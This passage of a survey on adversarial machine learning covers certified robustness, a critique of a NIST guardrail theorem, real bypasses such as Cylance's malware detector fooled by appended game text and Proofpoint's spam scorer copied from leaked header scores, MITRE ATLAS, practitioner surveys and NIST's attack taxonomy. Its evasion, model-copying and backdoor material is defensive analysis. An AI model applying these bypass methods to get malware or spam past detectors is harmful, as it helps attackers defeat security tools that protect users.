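Suppose an attacker shifts the picture by some distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the smoothed label stays the same as long as more than half of the shifted cloud still gets that label. The proof assumes only that the original classifier gives the label to at least 99% of the unshifted cloud. It therefore has to cover the worst case, which is the classifier that meets this condition but gives the label to the smallest share of the shifted cloud.

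That classifier places its 1% of other labels where the shift will do the most damage, which is as far as possible in the direction of the shift. Its boundary is then a flat surface at right angles to the shift, 2.33 standard deviations from the picture. Moving the cloud by d brings its centre d/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary, so the probability of the label falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

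In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability from 99% to 91%, a shift of 1.0 lowers it to 63%, and a shift of 1.16 lowers it to 50%. For any other classifier that starts at 99%, the probability stays at least this high after the same shifts. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the probability alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary changes its answer just beyond R.

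The number of noisy copies needed rises quickly with the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the samples only show that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 at σ = 0.5. With 10,000 copies, the limit is about 1.6. A developer can raise σ instead, but heavier noise hides more of the picture and lowers accuracy.

### How much change a radius allows

The radius of 1.16 limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, while the budget of 8/255 limits the change to each value, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture equally, the certificate covers changes of up to 1.16/√3072, or about 5/255 per value. In a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values, the same radius covers less than 1/255 per value. Covering a change of 8/255 to every value of that picture would require a radius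 of about 12.2.

The same certificate allows much larger changes if they are concentrated in a few pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 brightness steps to one pixel, 80 steps to ten pixels or 25 steps to a hundred. They add that large pictures remain recognisable under more noise, so a developer can use a larger σ and certify larger radii. That narrows the gap for ImageNet, but a large gap remains.

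### Accuracy and running cost

Certified accuracy has risen considerably since 2019. Carlini and colleagues improved the method in 2022 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before the picture reaches the classifier. But the diffusion model sometimes misestimates the noise and leaves a distorted picture. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues used a search like projected gradient descent to find noise that produces pictures especially hard to classify, then trained the classifier on those pictures. Attack methods therefore help raise proven as well as measured robustness.

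| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy on ImageNet, 2019 | Certified accuracy on ImageNet, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from 100 test pictures, so each could be off by nearly ten percentage points. On CIFAR-10, where Hedayatnia and colleagues used 500 pictures, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 46.6%, compared with 22% for the 2019 method.

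Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card. Predicting a label from 100 noisy copies, without certifying a radius, took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker can also force the classifier to abstain by changing a picture by slightly less than the certified radius, which leaves the two leading labels almost tied.

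More recent work uses fewer copies. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) take 2,000 runs of the model per picture as typical and replace most of them with a faster test, which they calibrate on a small set of unlabelled pictures. At a radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70% of ImageNet pictures, while the faster test approved 56% with 51 runs per picture, 50 of them to choose the label. The faster test gives a weaker guarantee. On average, at most 5% of future inputs will be approved with a label that an attack has changed, but any particular approval may be wrong.

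*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling, and with it any chance of sampling error, by limiting how fast the network's output can change. If moving the input by a distance d never moves the score by more than K · d, then a score that is m above the decision threshold has a certified radius of m/K. Multiplying the limits for all the layers gives a valid K, but it is usually far too large to be useful. LipNeXt keeps K at 1 by using layers that rotate or rearrange the data without stretching it. It has one to two billion weights, while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. At a radius of 1, it improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to eight percentage points over those networks.

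### A certified label can still be wrong

A certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of label, although researchers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Position* and point out that an adversarial example can also have a certificate.

Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 labels a picture "cat" with a certified radius of 0.3. An attacker makes a change of length 1.0, and the classifier now labels the picture "dog" with at least 90% probability. The operator sees the label "dog" with a certified radius of 0.64. This certificate is correct, since no further change shorter than 0.64 would alter the label, but the label is wrong because the attack has already happened.

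If the operator knew that no attacker could make a change longer than 0.6, the certificate would prove that the classifier gives the original picture the same label. In this example, the attacker exceeded that limit. Even without an attack, the label might be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, so it can be certified everywhere but is useless. Published certified accuracies avoid this problem because researchers start from clean test pictures and know the correct labels. An operator usually doesn't know the correct label or whether someone has altered the picture.

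Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater" and fear that users will take "guaranteed" to mean "secure" and neglect other precautions. They found in earlier work that attackers can use certificates to guide a search for adversarial examples, because the radius shows where there is no point in looking. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check a robustness claim, and would do little against a white-box attacker, who can compute the radius alone.

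Cullen and colleagues accept the counterargument that partial protection is still worth having, but think the risk of misplaced trust is greater. Their argument is a stronger objection to how people present certificates than to certificates themselves. A certificate rules out every attack within its radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Certificates also allow a fairer comparison between two models at the same radius, because the result depends on how tight the bounds are but not on how hard each designer tried to break the model.

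Certificates of this kind also assume that the attacker acts only after training. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test can detect.

### Changes that a distance does not capture

A specification has to describe the changes a model should withstand, and a small distance is often a poor description of them. Suppose a color picture of 32 by 32 pixels is black on the left and white on the right. Moving the dividing line one pixel to the left changes 96 values from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of √96, or about 9.8. That is more than eight times the radius of 1.16, although a person would hardly notice the shift. Cullen and colleagues list rotation and sideways movement among the changes that ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover.

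Text is harder still, because the number of edits doesn't measure the change in meaning. Researchers have built certificates for edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. Such a certificate can require the same answer when the answer should change, since deleting "not" from "do not send the money" reverses the meaning with a single edit. It can also leave out a polite paraphrase that changes every word but keeps the meaning, and so should get the same answer.

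People may not agree on which requests a chatbot's safety rules forbid. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". A user who sends this might want a history, an academic explanation or instructions for an attack. A proof about such a request needs a precise rule for telling these purposes apart, and a larger certified radius does not provide one.

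### Bounds on a whole system's failure rate

Regulators and buyers usually want to know how often a system will fail, which certificates for individual pictures do not show. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical bound on the failure rate as evidence for regulators. An authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and describes the variations the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then tests the system without needing to see its internals.

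1. Draw a random sample of inputs from one category, such as pictures that the system correctly labels "pedestrian".
2. Make many randomly altered versions of each input and record the model's highest confidence in any wrong label.
3. Check whether these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, and transform them if they do not.
4. Use the fitted distribution to estimate how often a random alteration would cause an error.
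5. Average the estimates over all the inputs and add a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the result is no higher than the authority's limit. In tests on the small ACAS Xu networks, where other researchers could compute the exact answer, the estimates were within 1% of it and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours.

The bound covers many more inputs than a smoothing certificate but gives less information about each one. Smoothing also samples random noise, but its theorem turns the result into a guarantee against the worst change within the radius. Levy and Perl estimate how often random changes cause errors, and state that their method does not measure resistance to deliberate attacks. A rare weakness that attackers would search for hardly affects their estimate.

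The normality assumption can also fail. When language models were given text with random typing errors, the scores often did not follow a normal distribution, even after transformation. The estimates in one such test were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact values, but without normality they have no formal guarantee.

The bound's most important assumption is that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. Levy and Perl say it becomes invalid as soon as conditions change. The low-compute test by Zargarbashi and colleagues also makes an assumption about future inputs, but a narrower one. It allows for the worst attack within the radius, but the pictures must resemble the calibration pictures before any attack. An attacker who starts from an unusual picture breaks that assumption.

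Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a car's emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, borrowed from aviation. They report no measurements. They calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. To shrink that margin to 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the developer would need more than 2 × 10¹⁸ sampled pictures, which would take over 70 years at a billion pictures a second. The limit is also a rate per hour, while the test measures failures per altered picture, and a car's camera takes many pictures in an hour. The method is more realistic for systems that can tolerate failure rates of one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

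### The NIST theorem

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. The agency concluded that developers should stop treating security as something they can finish before release. It recommended that they have teams constantly look for new attacks, update the guardrails continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

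The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement about a forbidden prompt only if given a valid proof. The first version of Vassilev's theorem assumes that prompts can be any length.

1. Fix a number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. So some forbidden prompts are not the output of any program that short.
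2. Write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that no program of n bits or fewer prints some prompt x, and then it prints x.
3. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store the number n. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. If the search succeeded, a short program would have printed a prompt that no short program can print. The checker can therefore never accept such a proof, even though the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.

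The unprovable statement concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether the guardrail blocks it. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks, and the search program in step 2 needs some way of listing them. The argument doesn't support the paper's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. It also applies to a guardrail that refuses every prompt, and no harmful prompt gets past that guardrail. Such a guardrail is useless, but a theorem about useful guardrails would need a definition of usefulness, which this one lacks.

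Real systems limit prompt length, so Vassilev adds a second version of the theorem for a finite set of prompts. If short programs can print every forbidden prompt, the statement about program length is false for all those prompts. The paper counts the checker's failure to prove this false statement as satisfying the theorem. A complete list could in principle classify every prompt in a finite set correctly, if people agreed on the classifications. The list would be far too long to build, but this serious practical obstacle doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem.

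NIST's advice has better support from experiments, such as the one in which attackers bypassed twelve recent language-model defences. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt, and says only that adding newly discovered prompts to the policy "may be effective". The theorem applies equally before and after each update, so it cannot show how much harder the update makes the attacker's search.

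## Deployed systems: documented cases, incident records and surveys

In 2019, researchers fooled models in two security products, the malware detector Cylance, then owned by BlackBerry, and an email filter from Proofpoint. Both owners responded in writing, leaving a public record of what they did.

### The Cylance malware detector

Cylance's malware detector examined a file in two stages. A parser extracted features, meaning measurable properties of the file, and a model then turned them into a score (BlackBerry, 2019). Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, studied both stages and found that the model gave great weight to text associated with a particular computer game. Adding some of this text to a malicious file, without rewriting the malware, usually improved the score enough for the detector to let the file through.

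Estimates of the attack's success rate differ. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* gives the researchers' own figures of 100% for the ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% for a sample of 384. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, put the rate at about 85% in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) and added that Cylance's internal tests had found 50%. CERT/CC considered the attack easy at either rate.

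Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019. By 21 July, BlackBerry had announced three changes.

- The parser now checked for tampering, so that manipulated features would not affect the score.
- The model now detected when certain features carried too much weight.
- The model no longer used the features that were easiest to tamper with.

BlackBerry's cloud service was already running the fix, and new software for customers' computers was due within days.

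The publication almost certainly caused these changes. Skylight had not warned the company beforehand, according to Loeb's (2019) *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. BlackBerry's first notice acknowledged the disclosure and promised a fix, and the company told CERT/CC it had learned of the flaw on 18 July. The changes also fit the attack too closely to be a routine update that happened to come the same week.

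It is less clear how much harder the detector became to fool. The company told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the flaw. CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the published text from working and to make similar text harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from attacks on neural networks in face recognition and self-driving cars. It had not tested the patched detector, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder. CERT/CC advised customers to add other layers of detection, and developers to test their models with public attack toolkits such as CleverHans and Foolbox, which came out of research on adversarial examples.

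Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that Skylight had rediscovered the "good word" attack on spam filters, which Lowd and Meek described in 2005. The product still had this weakness after fourteen years of published research, but a public demonstration on the product itself led to a patch in three days.

### The Proofpoint mail filter

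Proofpoint's filter wrote its spam scores into email headers, which most readers never see. Researchers at the firm Silent Break Security collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the scoring model. They studied the copy to learn which words improved a score, then wrote emails that did well on the live system. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* summarises the attack. In the image experiments of 2013, inputs that fooled one model had also fooled another.

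In March 2020, the attack received an entry in CVE, a public, numbered list of known software flaws. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) classifies it as "Incorrect Comparison", a category meant for ordinary programming errors.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity at 3.7 out of 10, or low. The rating counts a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. In other words, it treats the flaw as a leaked score and gives no weight to the unwanted emails that the leak might help someone deliver. Proofpoint gave several reasons for its assessment:

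- The attacked model detected only spam, not viruses or other malware.
- The leaked number was an interim score, which the product did not use directly to block mail.
- Most customers also used a newer scoring engine that updated itself in real time and separately for each recipient, so attackers could not copy it in the same way.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.

Proofpoint recommended a setting that rejects mail to non-existent addresses, because automatic replies to such mail could carry scores back to the sender. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers. The company announced no change to the model.

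The attack clearly prompted Proofpoint's advice, which the company wrote in reply to the CVE entry, but there is little evidence that the advice made the product more robust. Proofpoint already regarded the recommended setting as best practice, and it gave no figure for how many customers adopted it. Hiding the scores makes the model harder to copy, but no harder to fool once someone has a good copy. Hiding them may still have been a sensible response, since Raff and colleagues considered the whole system low-risk. The attack had left several other parts of it untouched.

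The Cylance flaw, which let malware through, has no CVE number, and CERT/CC left its severity score blank. Both omissions fit a complaint made by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues in early 2020. Their paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, noted that ordinary software had a shared system for numbering and scoring flaws and proposed something similar for machine learning.

### How cases enter MITRE ATLAS

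Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, also asked for a public collection of attacks on machine learning. They suggested extending ATT&CK, a catalogue of conventional cyberattacks maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE (2021) launched such a collection, ATLAS, in June 2021. It had 16 tactics, 14 of which came from ATT&CK, and 13 case studies, each describing an attack as a sequence of techniques. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as getting access to a model, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The case study on Cylance has six steps.

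The ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) counted 26 attack scenarios from 2016 to 2024, while EC-Council, which trains security staff, puts the number at 57. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that sixteen companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, helped add more than 20 case studies and more than 45 techniques. Much of the expansion concerned language models and AI agents. ATLAS now has monthly releases and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones.

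These numbers include only cases that somebody knew about and reported to MITRE, so they don't measure how often attacks happen. For example, a change to MITRE's files labelled *added Cylance case study* credits an outside individual with telling the maintainers about the case. More contributors will therefore produce more cases even if the number of attacks stays the same.

The way cases enter the catalogue also favours attacks by researchers, who want to publish, over attacks that a company discovers and would rather keep quiet. PromptRiskDB's copies of the Cylance and Proofpoint records (*Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* and its Proofpoint page) both label the case "Exercise". MITRE also runs a confidential scheme where anyone can report an incident. It removes identifying details and shares the data with a group of trusted contributors. The scheme probably brings in reports that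 companies would never publish, but outsiders can't count them.

The AI Incident Database has a different bias because it draws on reports in outlets such as the BBC and The New York Times, which are unlikely to cover a spam filter letting a message through. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* found 254 entries by searching the database for words such as "attack", but such a search can pick up incidents in which nobody tampered with a model.

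### Who carried out the attacks

Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most from ATLAS. They counted a case as fully real only if it happened outside research and somebody intended harm.

| Case | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance | Added text got malware past the detector | Security researchers |
| Proofpoint | A copied model helped spam get better scores | Security researchers |
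| Face-recognition service | A misconfigured server exposed its data and code | A third party, who reported it |
| Translation services | Queries supplied enough examples to copy a model | Academics |
| Face recognition | A printed patch on a hat hindered recognition | Academics |
| Voice recognition | An added sound made the system accept the wrong speaker | Academics |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed a face check and obtained $77 million | Criminals |
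| Google search | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results, which Microsoft denied | A competitor |

Only the tax fraud was clearly malicious and harmful. The fraudsters turned stolen photographs of other people into deepfakes, realistic fake videos that responded as a live person would. The fraud fits Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition of an adversarial example because the fraudsters deliberately made inputs that a model would misjudge. But it did not rely on faint changes to pixels, so a classifier trained to withstand changes of 8/255 would probably have offered no protection.

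The eight cases are not a random sample. Raff and colleagues left out cases without an independent source and attacks carried out entirely by hand, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages. Still, for most of the eight they found a remedy outside machine learning. The tax office, for instance, could have used fingerprints or made people register in person for a cryptographic key. For Cylance, they thought robust machine learning was one of the few workable answers, because anyone could buy the product and reverse-engineer it.

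### When a robust model is worth its cost

A company has to weigh a robust model's extra mistakes on ordinary inputs against the mistakes it prevents on attacked ones. Raff and colleagues compare the two with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy on inputs that are not attacked, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse on attacked inputs than on others. If all errors are equally serious, the ordinary model's error rate is 1 − (1 − p)A, and the robust model's is at most 1 − (A − z).

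- Ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, which equals 1 − A + pA.
- Robust model: 1 − A + z.

The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if z, the accuracy it loses, is smaller than pA, the share of inputs that are attacks multiplied by the ordinary model's accuracy on unattacked inputs. If that accuracy is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, the loss must be below 0.95 percentage points. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in the public ranking are on average 7.6 points less accurate than comparable ordinary models. With a loss that large, a robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than 8% of all inputs are attacks.

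The result can change if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary error. If one input in a thousand is an attack and the loss is still 7.6 points, the robust model pays off when each successful attack costs at least 87 times as much as an ordinary error. A bank may well face such a ratio, because customers often return money paid out by mistake and criminals do not.

The assumptions favour the robust model, which still fails against many attacks. They also leave out the cost of training it. However, p can change after a company chooses a model, because criminals who discover a weakness will come back to it. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become the easiest way in as companies improve their other security. They recommend robust models mainly for governments, financial institutions and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products.

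The effect of an attack on a model also depends on the system around it. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified self-driving car that moves between states such as lane keeping, passing, decelerating and stopped. Suppose an attacker tries to stop the car by making its vision model detect an obstacle that isn't there. A car designed for caution slows down and eventually stops, but one designed to keep moving drives around the imaginary obstacle, so the attacker fails to stop it even though the model made the intended error.

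The attacker can plan for this. Choi and colleagues give each attempt to force an action a probability of success and assume the car behaves normally when the attempt fails. They compute which action the attacker should try in each state to reach the goal soonest. The best choice in one state can depend on how vulnerable the models are in a later state, so testing each model separately would miss some dangers and exaggerate others. This early work uses an invented car, so it explains how a model's errors may or may not spread but provides no evidence about real vehicles.

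### What practitioners report

Kumar and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen had more than a thousand employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, health care or cybersecurity. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and was more worried about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware.

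Each organisation was asked to name the attack that would hurt it most.

| Attack | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Poisoning (tampering with training data) | 10 |
| Stealing a model | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing private data from a model) | 4 |
| Hidden backdoors | 4 |
| Finding out whose data the model was trained on | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Adversarial examples made from physical objects | 0 |

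The answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so the table contains a small error. The low ranking of physical attacks partly reflects the sample, which included no makers of cars or drones. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already protected them, because large companies such as Google and Facebook had released those libraries.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and asked whether they had ever seen somebody circumvent an AI system. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3%, said yes. Their descriptions give a different impression from the headline figure:

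- Nine were blank or too vague to classify.
- Six described data breaches.
- Four described other attacks unrelated to machine learning, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.
- Five described attacks on machine learning, two of them poisoning and three of them altered inputs.

Two of the three reports of altered inputs concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third report, in which job seekers had tailored their submissions to a recruitment system, was the only fairly clear case among 139 people.

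This probably understates how often people try to fool models. Elsewhere in the survey, a participant mentioned users who tested different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared the results so that others could get past the filters. These users were making adversarial examples by trial and error.

Participants who considered altered inputs irrelevant to their work often said that outsiders could not reach the data going into their model, or that nobody had a motive to alter it. Those can be good reasons, but some participants confused the model's inputs with its training data, so not everyone who dismissed the attack understood it correctly.

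Grosse and colleagues also found that people who had seen a circumvention reported more safeguards at their organisations, such as incident-response plans and documentation. This is the strongest evidence in the surveys that attacks lead to change, but it is weak, because the safeguards may instead have helped these organisations notice attacks that others miss. Most of the circumventions also had no clear connection to adversarial examples, and the safeguards listed were mostly general precautions.

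The respondents may know more about the subject than most practitioners do, because Grosse and colleagues recruited some of them in online groups, including one for users of a toolkit for attacking and defending models. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a survey by Boenisch and colleagues in which 24% of practitioners had never heard of any of the common types of attack. Appel's literature review also confirms Kumar and colleagues' finding that research concentrates on altered inputs, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. All three surveys predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their figures may not describe companies that now run chatbots and AI agents.

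### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry published "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack in the real world.

Attackers might not bother with gradient-based attacks on systems that look for intruders in network traffic. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), attackers normally can't see the model's weights or send it test inputs. The measurements that the model uses also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each of them freely, as one can with pixels. The most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues'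 statement that no attacker is known to have used gradients, but it did not include a new search for incidents.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) criticize adversarial-example research in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They counted more than 18,000 works citing the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, over 7,700 of them on adversarial examples in image classification, but found no documented case in which a malicious actor had caused harm by using gradient-based adversarial examples against a production system. People who try to fool vision systems typically do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

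Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of Cisco, want researchers to estimate how often attackers would use a technique and how much harm it would do, as well as whether it works. They see the same gap in phishing research. Studies show that language models write effective phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing between 2022 and 2023, and writing the emails may never have been what limited criminals.

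Their claim about adversarial examples is narrower than it may sound. The new cases in ATLAS would refute it only if, in one of them, a malicious attacker used gradients against a production system and caused actual harm. The Cylance attack worked on a production system, but researchers carried it out. The tax fraud caused great harm, but the fraudsters are not known to have used gradients to alter their videos. Both cases are compatible with the claim, though they show that outsiders can fool deployed models and that criminals have profited from doing so.

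*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the one that works best and repeats. A gradient-based attack is much the same search, but it finds promising changes sooner. A test that uses gradients may therefore reveal weaknesses that attackers would eventually find anyway if they can try many inputs, but it exaggerates the danger if they get only one or two blind attempts.

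Defenders of the research can reply that successful prevention leaves no record. Neither BlackBerry's account nor CERT/CC's note mentions any criminal use of the Cylance bypass, possibly because of the patch. Successful attacks can also go unrecorded. An investigator who finds a malicious file that got past a detector usually can't tell whether its author used gradients, guesswork or luck. Companies also have little reason to publicise such failures. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that security staff give attacks on models low priority because they see few of them. Staff who aren't looking for such attacks will also record fewer of them.

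For these reasons, the absence of recorded cases is weaker evidence than it first appears, and it can't show that the research prevented any attacks. In 2020, only three of the 25 organisations that answered Kumar and colleagues said they secured their machine-learning systems at all, so defences built into models can hardly explain why so few attacks became known. Attackers probably either had easier options or were stopped by ordinary precautions such as limited access. The best evidence of prevention would be companies' records of attacks that their defences blocked, compared with what happened to similar systems without those defences.

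Past incidents may also be a poor guide to future ones. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect criminals to adopt a technique if it lowers their costs, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill or gets them past defences. Gradient-based attacks have long required considerable skill, but AI agents that can write them, like those that broke some of the published image defences, could remove that obstacle. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that the danger may grow as vision models gain more direct control over physical systems.

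### More papers on attacks than on defences

Developers can do less about a flaw that nobody knows how to fix. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) asks whether researchers put too little effort into defences. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 detailed reviews of AI security into attacks and defences, leaving out those that were neither. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Eleven of the reviews cited more attacks than defences.

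The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are counted. A review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while a review of certified robustness cites 19 and 162. With duplicates included, the ratio across all 16 reviews is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the review of black-box attacks, and rises to 1.92 if the review of certified robustness is left out instead. Attack papers outnumber defence papers in all three counts.

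Zhang also counted papers in 21 other surveys. In the 15 that allowed a comparison, the average ratio of attack to defence papers was 2.15. That average gives a small, lopsided survey as much weight as a large, balanced one. The average survey cited about 42 attack papers and 29 defence papers, a ratio of about 1.4. These surveys also cover privacy, deepfakes and model theft. Only three of the surveys on adversarial examples allowed a comparison, and their ratios were 0.60, 1.81 and 3.57.

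The balance between attacks and defences differs more clearly by publication venue. Papers from security conferences and journals included 2.1 attacks for every defence, compared with 1.12 at AI venues. Defences outnumbered attacks at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, while at the computer-vision conference CVPR there were more than four attacks for every defence.

Zhang attributes the imbalance to incentives. An attack paper needs to show only one failure, perhaps under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. A defence also loses its value when someone breaks it, whereas a published attack still counts as a discovery after someone fixes the flaw. An academic can demonstrate a flaw in a laboratory, but building a reliable defence into a product may require a company's engineers and hardware changes.

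The counts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Zhang is unconvinced by the alternative that a young field has to identify the dangers first, when applied to well-studied topics such as adversarial examples. The gap between attacks and defences widened from 2017 to 2022, when one might have expected it to close. It appears to narrow after that, but the recent figures are unreliable because reviews take years to cover new papers.

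A more serious objection is that companies may have defences that they don't publish. Zhang cites a review of model theft whose authors knew of no industry defences against several kinds of attack, and takes this as a sign of how little companies disclose. Defences may therefore be less scarce than the public record suggests, but people outside a company cannot test or learn from those it keeps unpublished. Some known defences may also go unused for years because they slow a product down or lower its accuracy. Zhang accepts that more papers alone would not solve that problem and also calls for more work on deployment and maintenance.

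## Standards, law and aviation certification

A company with no commercial reason to make its model robust may still do so if a regulator or customer requires it. Since 2019, standards bodies and legislators have taken much of their wording for such requirements from research on adversarial examples. This wording shows that officials adopted ideas from the research, but we need other evidence to show that products improved as a result.

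### The NIST taxonomy

NIST drafted its first catalogue of attacks on machine learning in October 2019 and replaced it with a new draft in 2023. It approved the first final edition on 2 January 2024 and warned that nobody had a foolproof way to protect AI systems, SecurityWeek reported. According to Cisco, whose staff helped write the next edition, the 2024 edition concentrated on predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast.

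In the March 2025 edition, NIST expanded the material on generative AI and gave each attack an identifier. Evasion, its name for attacks that use adversarial examples, is NISTAML.022, and prompt injection is NISTAML.018. In the slide presentation *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) explained that the identifiers let people refer to an attack precisely and help companies build products that check compliance. The section on agents, AI systems that use software tools to take actions, filled less than a page.

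In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure such agents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cited research by NIST staff on how attackers can hijack them. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, which focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. The draft also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". All five authors worked on the 2025 edition. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December.

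Attack experiments have influenced NIST's advice as well as its vocabulary. The 2025 edition cites the work that bypassed ten detectors, the attacks on defences that hide gradients, and the study that circumvented thirteen defences. It then names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the only three kinds of defence that have held up. A developer who follows this advice will avoid many methods that researchers have already broken, but the document can't show how many developers follow it.

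NIST also acknowledges that these three defences reduce accuracy and take computing time, and that many tasks have no algorithm that is secure even in theory. For that reason, it calls the design of mitigations "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". It adds that papers on defences use such different assumptions and methods that readers often can't compare their results.

NIST thinks formal verification could provide much-needed guarantees, but notes that its cost has kept it rare. In avionics and cryptography, developers mainly use it where regulations require it. If the same happens with neural networks, proofs will become common in products only when regulations require them.

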